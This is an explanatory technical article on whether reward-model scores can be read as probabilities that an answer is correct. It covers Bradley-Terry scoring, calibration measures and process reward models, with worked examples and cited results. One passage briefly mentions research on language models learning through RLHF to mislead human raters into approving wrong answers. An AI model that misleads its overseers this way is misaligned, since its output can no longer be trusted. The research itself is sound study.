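# Reward-model scores and the probability that an answer is correct

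## What is a reward model, and what would make its score a probability?

A reward model is a language model that scores answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better answer. Developers use these numbers to train other language models, choose between candidate answers and compare systems. For most reward models, there is little reason to read a high score as meaning that an answer is probably right, because the training data record which answers people liked without marking them as right or wrong.

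Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Most people can still compare two replies and say which they prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model, now called the "policy", write answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces human raters at this step because they could not read everything the policy writes during training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers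 can reward the result of the check instead, so learned reward models matter most for other tasks. Lambert treats training on such checks as a separate stage.

Reward models have uses beyond training the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes filtering, where developers generate many answers and fine-tune a model only on the top-scoring ones, and ranking answers at the time of use. In best-of-N, a simple form of ranking, the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers also use language models as judges in benchmarks that compare chatbots. Best-of-N needs only a correct ordering of the answers, but a service that withholds every answer with less than an 80% chance of being correct needs an actual probability.

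### Three kinds of reward model

A classifier reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, the head, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a rater preferred and one the rater rejected. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network and produces no text. Many papers, including the survey by Zhong and colleagues, call these models "discriminative".

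An implicit reward is a score computed from a model that was not trained to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Researchers can then score an answer by comparing the probability the trained policy gives it with the probability a reference model gives it. The reference model is usually the same model before DPO. Zhong and colleagues note that methods of this kind generally do worse at reward modelling than models trained explicitly for it.

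A generative reward model evaluates answers through ordinary language-model output. Typically, the model receives instructions, a question and two answers, then writes a short comparison and a verdict for one answer or a tie. Lambert illustrates this set-up with a well-known judging prompt. Other versions use the probability that the model assigns to a verdict word instead of generated text. *RRC* (2026) describes the move from discriminative to generative models as a major development in the field, with written reasoning before the verdict as a crucial part.

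*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) instead counts implicit models as a subtype of discriminative ones, since both return only a number. Keeping the two separate is better for questions about probability, because their numbers are calculated differently.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most classifier reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that an item wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Reward models work with the logarithms of the strengths, which can be any number, positive or negative. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model becomes

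P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the result.

Using σ assumes that people choose in a particular way. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by treating the difference in quality between two answers as random. The difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve, with mean r_A − r_B and a fixed spread, and A wins whenever the difference is positive. Under this assumption, which may or may not hold, a score gap of 2 means that people choose A equally consistently for a poem and for a tax question.

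For each training pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower it is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) shows that the size of the gradient from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where σ is the logistic function and the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A pair that the model gets wrong by 2 points therefore produces a gradient about seven times as large as a pair that it gets right by 2.

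With enough data and a flexible enough model, this procedure should make σ(r_A − r_B) match the probability that a rater prefers A to B. If 70% of raters would prefer A, the average loss over many raters is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is exactly 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. In practice, large networks often don't learn the correct probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied image and text classifiers trained on the same kind of loss. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and its confidence then exceeds its accuracy on new examples.

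Even a perfectly fitted model would reproduce only the frequency of the event its labels record. An outcome reward model, for example, can have almost the same architecture as a Bradley-Terry model, but developers train it on single answers labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The loss pushes σ(score) towards 1 for correct answers and towards 0 for incorrect ones, so σ(score) estimates the probability that an answer is correct, though the estimate may be poor. Lambert warns against confusing this with a Bradley-Terry model whose training pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer. That model still learns from comparisons, and its formula gives the probability that one answer wins against another.

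### Calibration is always to some event

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens:

P(event | stated probability = p) = p, for every value of p.

The event should have occurred in 80% of the cases in which the forecaster stated 0.8, and likewise for every other value it uses. For the classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied, the event was that the predicted label was correct.

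Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so errors within the collection can cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who states a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of situation. It rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, which averages to 30%. Similarly, a reward model might assign 0.8 to mathematics answers, of which 70% are correct, and to trivia answers, of which 90% are correct. If the two groups are equally large, the model is calibrated on them combined, but its scores are too high for mathematics and too low for trivia.

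The definition has a blank in it, the word "event", and a number between 0 and 1 is not yet the probability of anything until someone fills that blank. Applying σ to a score supplies the number and leaves the blank open. Three events compete for the place:

- One annotator, drawn at random, prefers A to B. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define this probability as the fraction of the annotator population that prefers A.
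- Most annotators prefer A to B.
- A is correct, by a standard that does not depend on anyone's preference, such as a reference answer or a test.

Suppose a prompt asks for the date of a treaty, and 60% of annotators prefer answer A because it reads better than answer B, even though A gives the wrong year. The probability that one random annotator prefers A is 0.6, and the probability that a majority of five random annotators prefers it is 0.68. The probability that a majority of the whole population prefers A is 1, because 60% of them do. The probability that A is correct is 0. If a reward model outputs 0.6 for this pair, its output is the correct probability that one random annotator prefers A, but it is far from the probability that A is correct.

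Even the difference between one annotator and the majority matters in practice, because developers commonly collect several judgments per pair and keep only the majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets, excluding pairs with only slight preferences. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, mostly over matters of taste such as length and format. The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry models from the same base model on majority votes and on individual judgments. Both used the same formula, but the labels determined whether it gave the probability that the majority would prefer an answer or that a single annotator would. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the average probability for that choice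 was 0.79 after training on majority votes and 0.67 after training on individual judgments.

The gap between preference and correctness is wider. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of people's overall scores for answers on the types of error that annotators found in them. Refusing to answer had the strongest influence, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects related findings: people rate assertive answers as more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them, while preference models favour longer answers. Preference can still indicate correctness, but how strongly it does so has to be measured, and some experiments therefore assess the two separately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on human preferences and on verifiable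 correctness, using separate datasets. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tracks how often answers are correct, how often people approve of them, and how often people approve of a wrong one.

Answers A and B may both be right or both be wrong, so their probabilities of being correct need not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A, which must.

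Writers are not always clear about which event the probability refers to. Lambert introduces reward models as giving the probability that an input is "of high quality", and explains only in a parenthesis that this means being the chosen answer in a pair. Thies and colleagues observe that "calibration" has several senses in work on RLHF, some of which concern a chatbot's confidence in its own answers rather than reward models. They also prove that the choice of event matters even when all the events are rankings. A model calibrated for complete rankings of several answers is also calibrated for comparisons within smaller groups of those answers, but the reverse does not hold.

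### Measuring calibration, and what the measures miss

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins of similar stated probability. In each bin they take the distance between the average stated probability and the observed frequency of the event, and they average these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

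ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. Without the weights, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, differences in bin size would bias the result.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and another 100 a probability of 0.6, and 60 answers in each group are correct. The gap between the probability and the fraction correct is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

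A rule that states 0.6 for every answer without reading it would have an ECE of zero on these 200 answers, because 120 of them, or 60%, are correct. The rule is perfectly calibrated on these answers but cannot tell a correct one from an incorrect one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that ECE can even favour a constant forecast over the true probabilities. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. A forecaster who states the exact true probability every time has an ECE of at least 1/3 if nearby forecasts are not grouped, because practically every forecast is then in its own bin with a single outcome.

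Grouping answers into bins removes that problem, but the result then depends on the choice of bins, which *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) lists among the ambiguities of ECE. Suppose 100 answers score 0.8 and 70 of them are correct, while another 100 score 0.7 and 80 of them are correct. The ECE is 0.1 if each score has its own bin, but zero if one bin holds both, because the errors cancel.

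The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In Roitman's example, an email has a 0.7 chance of being spam, and the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 but 0.25 for either 0.9 or 0.5. The score does not show where the error comes from. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) points out that 0.5, the right forecast for a fair coin flip, still scores 0.25. Conversely, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that a model can reach a low score through high accuracy while its calibration stays poor.

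AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be computed from raw reward scores. It does not measure calibration, since halving every stated probability leaves it unchanged.

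The table applies all three measures to 200 answers, 120 of them correct. Each model except the constant rule sorts the answers into two groups of 100.

| Stated probabilities | Correct answers per group | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 60 and 60 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 120 of 200 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 90 and 30 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
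| 0.99 and 0.7 | 90 and 30 | 0.245 | 0.234 | 0.81 |

The model in the last row has the worst ECE of the four, but it is far more useful than the constant rule and has a slightly better Brier score. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives a clearer example with two rain forecasters. One always predicts the base rate. The other almost always predicts 100% before rain and 0% before dry weather, but is miscalibrated when it predicts something close to 50%. For any decision that depends on the weather, acting on the miscalibrated forecasts works at least as well on average as acting on the base rate.

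The model in the last row is also easy to repair. Someone with enough labelled answers could change its 0.99 to 0.9 and its 0.7 to 0.3, and it would then give the same scores as the model in the row above. Changing the scores this way can't help the constant rule, because that rule gives every answer the same number.

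## Does a single reward score say how likely an answer is to be correct?

A single score from a Bradley-Terry reward model does not show how likely an answer is to be correct. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so the size of one score has no fixed meaning. The training data also records which answer people preferred, and they may not have preferred the correct one. A reward model trained on answers marked correct or incorrect does estimate the probability of correctness, but the estimate can be wrong when the answers come from a different policy than the one that wrote the training answers.

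### The zero point is arbitrary

Take a reward model that gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y). Make a second model by adding an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

For a training pair that shares a prompt, the loss of the second model is

−log σ(r′(x, y_chosen) − r′(x, y_rejected))

= −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) + c(x) − r(x, y_rejected) − c(x))

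= −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

which is the loss of the first model. The term c(x) cancels in every pair, so more comparisons of the same kind can never show which model is the right one. The added amount could be 5 for every prompt, or 5 for chemistry questions and −20 for requests for poems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that the two models also pick the same answer in best-of-N and have the same accuracy on pairs, so the usual benchmarks cannot tell them apart either.

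Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) find the same limit in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. In their theory, a neural network trained on enough comparisons can recover the underlying rewards, but only up to an additive constant. They also argue for comparing answers to different prompts, which developers rarely do. Such comparisons would remove much of the freedom to shift each prompt's scores separately, because the amounts added to the two prompts' scores cancel only if they are equal. But adding the same constant to every score would still leave the loss unchanged, so σ(score) would remain arbitrary.

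The loss doesn't determine these offsets, but a trained model still ends up with some, and they can be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of answers that scored highest. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each prompt's scores the model's average score on a separate set of answers to that prompt, which removes any offset without changing the ranking within the prompt. Selecting by the adjusted scores gave worse answers for all six models, and for the three trained on pairwise preferences the average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Evidently, prompts with higher scores had tended to have better answers.

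The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, and training for this directly seems to work better. In a further experiment, the same researchers trained small models so that each prompt's average score matched the average human rating of its answers. The answers these models selected were rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by comparable Bradley-Terry models. Per-prompt offsets can therefore help to rank answers to different prompts, but they do not make σ(score) the probability that an answer is correct.

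### What the comparisons record

Suppose a policy writes four wrong answers to a difficult problem, and raters consistently prefer the one with the tidiest working. Training the reward model on these preferences raises that answer's score above the other three. The loss has the same form for a pair of wrong answers as for a pair with one right answer, so the label "chosen" does not show whether an answer is correct. When both answers in a pair are correct, one of them still has to be labeled "rejected".

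On hard problems, a model's answers are often all wrong. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempted each of 5,584 competition mathematics problems eight times. On 823 of them, or about 15%, all eight answers were wrong, so the top-scoring answer would be wrong whichever reward model scored them.

Annotators may choose between a right and a wrong answer for reasons other than correctness, such as length, style or tone. Sun and colleagues attribute the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes to the annotators, each of whom adds a personal bias to the true value of each answer. Biases that differ from person to person average out, but if nearly all annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the fitted scores include it as part of an answer's value.

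*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly argues that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent raters' consistent habits, such as preferring familiar formats or concise answers. The scores then rank the worse answer first whenever the difference in format outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed.

The effect can also spread from one kind of prompt to another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may give those features more weight even for prompts where they are irrelevant. A detailed, polite answer with the wrong date would then get a higher score for its detail and politeness.

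### Applying the sigmoid to one score

Applying σ to a single score gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks whether 1,009 is prime. Answer A is "yes" and scores 3.2, while answer B is "no" and scores 2.1. Applying σ to the difference of 1.1 gives 0.75, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A to B. Applying σ to each score separately gives 0.96 for A and 0.89 for B. These can't both be probabilities of correctness, because exactly one answer is right and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

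Adding the same amount to both scores does not change how well they fit the training data, so all four rows of the table fit it equally well.

| Added to both scores | Score of A | Score of B | σ(gap) | σ(score of A) | σ(score of B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.9997 | 0.9992 |
| −5 | −1.8 | −2.9 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| −2.65 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

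In the last row, the separate values add up to 1 only because subtracting 2.65 puts the two scores at equal distances from zero. Another pair of answers would need a different number subtracted. There is also no reason to think 0.63 is the right probability for A.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the chance that an answer wins a comparison with another as proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's score. Converting this to a probability requires dividing by the sum of e^r for both answers, so one score is not enough. Using σ(score) amounts to comparing the answer with a hypothetical answer that scores zero. Because the zero point is arbitrary, that hypothetical answer could be excellent or terrible.

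Agnihotri and Kapoor measured how far σ(score) can be from the probability that an answer is correct. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a Bradley-Terry-style classifier trained on 26 million preference pairs, to score answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. The test included 1,024 answers from each of five areas: competition mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and programming. On average, σ(score) was 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

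Most of that error is a general overestimate. Someone who read σ(score) as the probability of being correct would have expected about nine in ten answers to be correct, but fewer than half were. The gap between the average stated probability and the share of correct answers is 0.43, and the ECE can never be smaller than this gap. A correct answer still scored above an incorrect one about 71% of the time.

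This result is for one reward model, and another could err in the other direction. Lambert and colleagues, who introduced the RewardBench benchmark, plotted the scores that several classifier reward models gave to its answers. The size and spread of the scores differed from model to model. Few models had Gaussian (bell-shaped) score distributions, fewer had scores centred on zero, and none had both. A score of 2 might therefore be among the highest for one model and among the lowest for another, yet σ(2) is 0.88 for both. Any rule for turning scores into probabilities has to be fitted to each reward model.

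Developers have had little reason to set the zero point of the scores, because picking the best answer requires only that the scores rank the answers correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that any transformation of the scores that preserves their order will therefore do. One such transformation makes every σ(score) close to 1.

### Reward models trained on correct and incorrect answers

Outcome reward models are trained on individually labelled answers, with a loss of −log σ(r) for a correct answer and −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. This loss doesn't subtract one score from another, so a constant added to every score doesn't cancel out.

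In the PPE test, 47% of the answers are correct. On a set like this, a model that gives every answer a probability of 0.90 has an average loss of 1.27, while one that gives every answer 0.47 has an average loss of 0.69. Training on these labels would therefore push the scores down until their general level was about right. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change the Bradley-Terry loss.

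A process reward model (PRM) scores a solution step by step instead of only at the end. Researchers use PRMs mainly for mathematics, to decide which half-finished solutions are worth continuing. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but not all PRMs estimate the probability of the same event. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings:

- The step is correct. In one version of this, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the solution so far contains an error. Once there has been an error, every later stage of the solution counts as erroneous too.
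- The final answer will be correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score in this way, as the probability of eventual success given the problem and the steps so far.

A partial solution can be correct so far and still be unlikely to lead to a correct answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed solutions by Qwen3-1.7B to hard problems and used a larger language model to find the first wrong step in each. They then had Qwen3-1.7B complete each solution four times from just before that step and four times from just after it. It reached the right answer 13% of the time from just before the step and 7% of the time from just after, because it sometimes recovered from the error. If the larger model located the errors correctly, all the steps before them were sound, and a process reward model (PRM) for step correctness should score those steps close to 1, even though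 the probability of eventual success was only 0.13.

### How well calibrated are process reward models?

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested whether PRM scores match the probability of eventual success. A language model wrote eight solutions to each question, then continued each solution eight times from every step. If six of the eight continuations reached the right answer, the estimated probability of success at that step was 6/8, or 0.75. The researchers compared these estimates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they chose because it was the best small open PRM on an existing benchmark.

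They repeated this with six language models on two sets of problems. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and the AIME set has 60 much harder ones from an American invitational competition. The PRM generally overestimated the chance of success, and it often gave scores near 1 to solutions that almost never led to a correct answer.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected the same kind of data on 500 separate training questions and fine-tuned the PRM on it. The fine-tuned PRM gives low, middle and high estimates of the success probability (its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles) instead of a single number. The table shows the ECE before and after fine-tuning, using the middle estimate. "Solved" is the share of problems each language model gets right in a single attempt.

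| Language model writing the solutions | MATH500: solved | ECE before | ECE after | AIME: solved | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
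| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

On MATH500, the uncorrected scores were worst for the weakest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and best for the strongest. On AIME the order was roughly reversed, although this depends on the measure. When Park and colleagues weighted all score ranges equally, rather than by the number of cases in each, Llama-3.2-1B had the largest error on AIME too, at 0.49.

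These errors are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the probability of success. If the true probability is 0.5, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.18. Second, the PRM was originally trained on labels from a mixture of sources, filtered for agreement, rather than on records of how often these six language models succeed. Part of the overestimate may come from treating a score for sound reasoning as a forecast of success.

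Park and colleagues also tried three simpler corrections that each apply one fixed rule to every score. These helped when the PRM's scores were consistently too high, but they generally failed on AIME. A fixed rule corrects equal scores equally, even if one is for an easy question and the other for a hard one, while fine-tuning can take the question into account. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tested the same three rules and also found that they did worse on most measures than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning.

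It is less certain that fine-tuning on ordinary problems fixes the scores on much harder ones. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tested a different correction method on the same PRM and the same six language models, using calibration data from Park and colleagues. It cut the ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, but the remaining error on AIME was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. Their own version of the earlier method, which trained only a single added layer, did even worse on average. The figures in the two papers are not directly comparable, since even the uncorrected PRM has an ECE of 0.77 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME in the later paper and 0.51 in the earlier one. Still, the very low errors in the last column of the table may not carry over to other set-ups.

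### Why the probability depends on the policy

The probability that a half-finished solution will succeed depends on which model finishes it. Park and colleagues accordingly define it as the probability that a given language model reaches a correct answer from that point. The PRM receives the question and the steps so far, but not which model will continue or how that model will generate text. Before the first step, the PRM receives only the question, so it has to give the same score whichever model is about to attempt it. But Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the MATH500 problems and Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80%, so a single set of scores can't be right for both.

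Developers can fit the PRM to one language model's continuations, as Park and colleagues did, but the scores then describe that model's chances of reaching a correct answer. Labels for step correctness avoid this problem because a step's validity doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

With a finished answer there is nothing left to continue, and its correctness no longer depends on any policy. The meaning of its score still depends on where the answer came from. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If half of a policy's answers are correct, then 80% of its high-scoring answers are correct. If only 17% are correct, the share among high-scoring answers is

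(0.17 × 0.8) / (0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.2) = 0.45.

The reward model distinguishes correct from incorrect answers equally well in both cases, but an answer with the same high score has a 0.80 probability of being correct in one case and 0.45 in the other.

Agnihotri and Kapoor observed a shift of this kind. They adjusted a judge's probabilities using 1,024 labelled mathematics answers by four other language models, then used the judge, without further changes, to train Qwen3-1.7B. On the full set of training problems, its probabilities were slightly too low, with an ECE of 0.074. In a separate run, they trained only on the 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had originally solved at most three times out of eight. On these harder problems, the judge's probabilities were too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. It still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC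 of 0.89.

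## Does the gap between two scores say how likely people are to prefer one answer?

In a Bradley-Terry model, applying σ to the gap r_A − r_B gives an estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The scores' arbitrary zero point doesn't affect this estimate because it cancels in the subtraction. The estimate should be good if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the labels come from the people whose preferences matter, and there are enough labels. But reward models usually learn from one label per pair, which tends to make the gaps too wide, and they are poor at recognising which pairs divide people.

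### When the gap is a preference probability

The formula depends on differences between annotators' biases following a logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues note that a Gaussian distribution would instead give Thurstone's model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry. In that model, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.52, and applying σ to that gap would give 63% instead of 70%.

For any three answers A, B and C, the formula also uses the preference rates for A over B and B over C to determine the rate for A over C. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the score gaps add up and the model predicts that 84% prefer A to C. People's actual preferences may not follow this rule. Suppose a third of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds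 prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

The labels also have to represent the population of interest, and cleaning a dataset can make them less representative. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators per pair which answer was better and by how much. They kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The filtering probably made the labels cleaner, but few of the remaining 7,118 pairs divide people, so score gaps fitted to them reflect much more agreement than the real population has.

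Reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per answer than the Bradley-Terry model was made for. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models met in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little to estimate its score directly, so the network has to predict the score from features that many answers share. Sun and colleagues prove that enough comparisons recover the underlying rewards, provided that those rewards are a smooth enough function of the features. Their bound is weaker for lopsided pairs, though this matters little to someone who only wants the probability. It is weaker because the gap changes quickly when the probability is near 0 or 1. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the gap, while going from 0.98 to 0.99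 adds 0.70.

### How single labels widen the gap

Suppose 7 of 10 annotators prefer A to B. If all ten votes are in the training data, the average loss at a gap of g is

−0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g).

The combined loss on the ten votes is lowest at a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, as in the earlier example. Widening the gap further lowers the loss on the seven votes for A but raises the loss on the three votes for B by more.

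If the data contain only a single label for A, the loss is −log σ(g), and nothing pulls the gap back.

| Gap | σ(gap) | Average loss, seven votes for A and three for B | Loss, one label for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.51 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.00 | 0.00005 |

The last column has no minimum. A network flexible enough to set the gap for each training pair separately can keep lowering its loss by widening every gap without limit. Guo and colleagues observed the same growth in confidence in other classifiers. If the label is one random annotator's vote, the network will also widen the gap in the wrong direction for about three in ten pairs like this one. If the label is the majority's choice, a huge gap is correct in that the majority prefers A, but it no longer shows what share of people do.

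The problem does not show up in accuracy. If a model picks the majority's answer on many new pairs that split people 70 to 30, it matches a random annotator 70% of the time whether it states a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. But its average loss is 0.61 if it states 0.7 and 1.39 if it states 0.99, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by stating 0.5 for every pair.

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that a reward model can usually pick the preferred answer and still be far off about how likely people are to prefer it. They used a strong reward model to simulate a population, which gave them a "true" preference probability for every pair, and trained smaller models on 32,768 labelled pairs. When every label named a winner, a model based on Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 6.48 against the simulated probabilities. When a quarter of the training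 pairs were labelled as ties, the loss was 0.60. Accuracy hardly changed, at 94% and 95%. For a model based on Llama-3.2-1B, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33.

Single labels are not always this harmful. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues drew each label at random according to the simulated probability, so a pair with a probability of 0.7 had a 30% chance of being labelled the other way. The Gemma model's loss was 0.571, almost the same as the 0.570 it reached with the exact probabilities. The two experiments used different training sets, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. One likely benefit of random labels is that similar pairs sometimes get opposite labels, which penalises a model for giving either label too high a probability.

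### What keeps the gaps in check

That penalty works only if the model treats the pairs alike. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a long answer and a short one, and 70 of the labels favour the long answer. A model that can use only length must give every pair the same gap, and the gap that best fits the labels is 0.85, the same as if one pair had received all 100 votes. A large network can also use incidental details to tell the pairs apart, and with enough passes through the data it can memorise each label.

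Stopping training early limits how far the network widens the gap between two scores. Halpern and colleagues trained for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, as many earlier reward-modelling studies had done. The network therefore could not widen the gap further by training on the same labelled pair again.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights or large scores, also keeps the gaps finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty. Suppose the loss for one label is −log σ(g) + λg²/2, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 the best gap is about 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.84. With λ = 0.01 it is about 3.4, which gives 0.97. Neither probability measures how many people prefer A. Developers can choose λ, or when to stop training, by measuring the loss on held-out votes. If they choose by accuracy instead, the scores may have almost any scale.

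### Pairs that divide people

Well-calibrated gaps are often small. Lambert and colleagues write that older preference test sets, such as Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's Learning to Summarize, have accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70%, which they attribute to disagreement between annotators. If even the best possible model matches an individual label only 65% of the time, the probability it assigns to the answer it picks should average 0.65. A probability of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of 0.62. A model that routinely produces gaps of 3 on such data is badly overconfident, even if its accuracy is at the ceiling.

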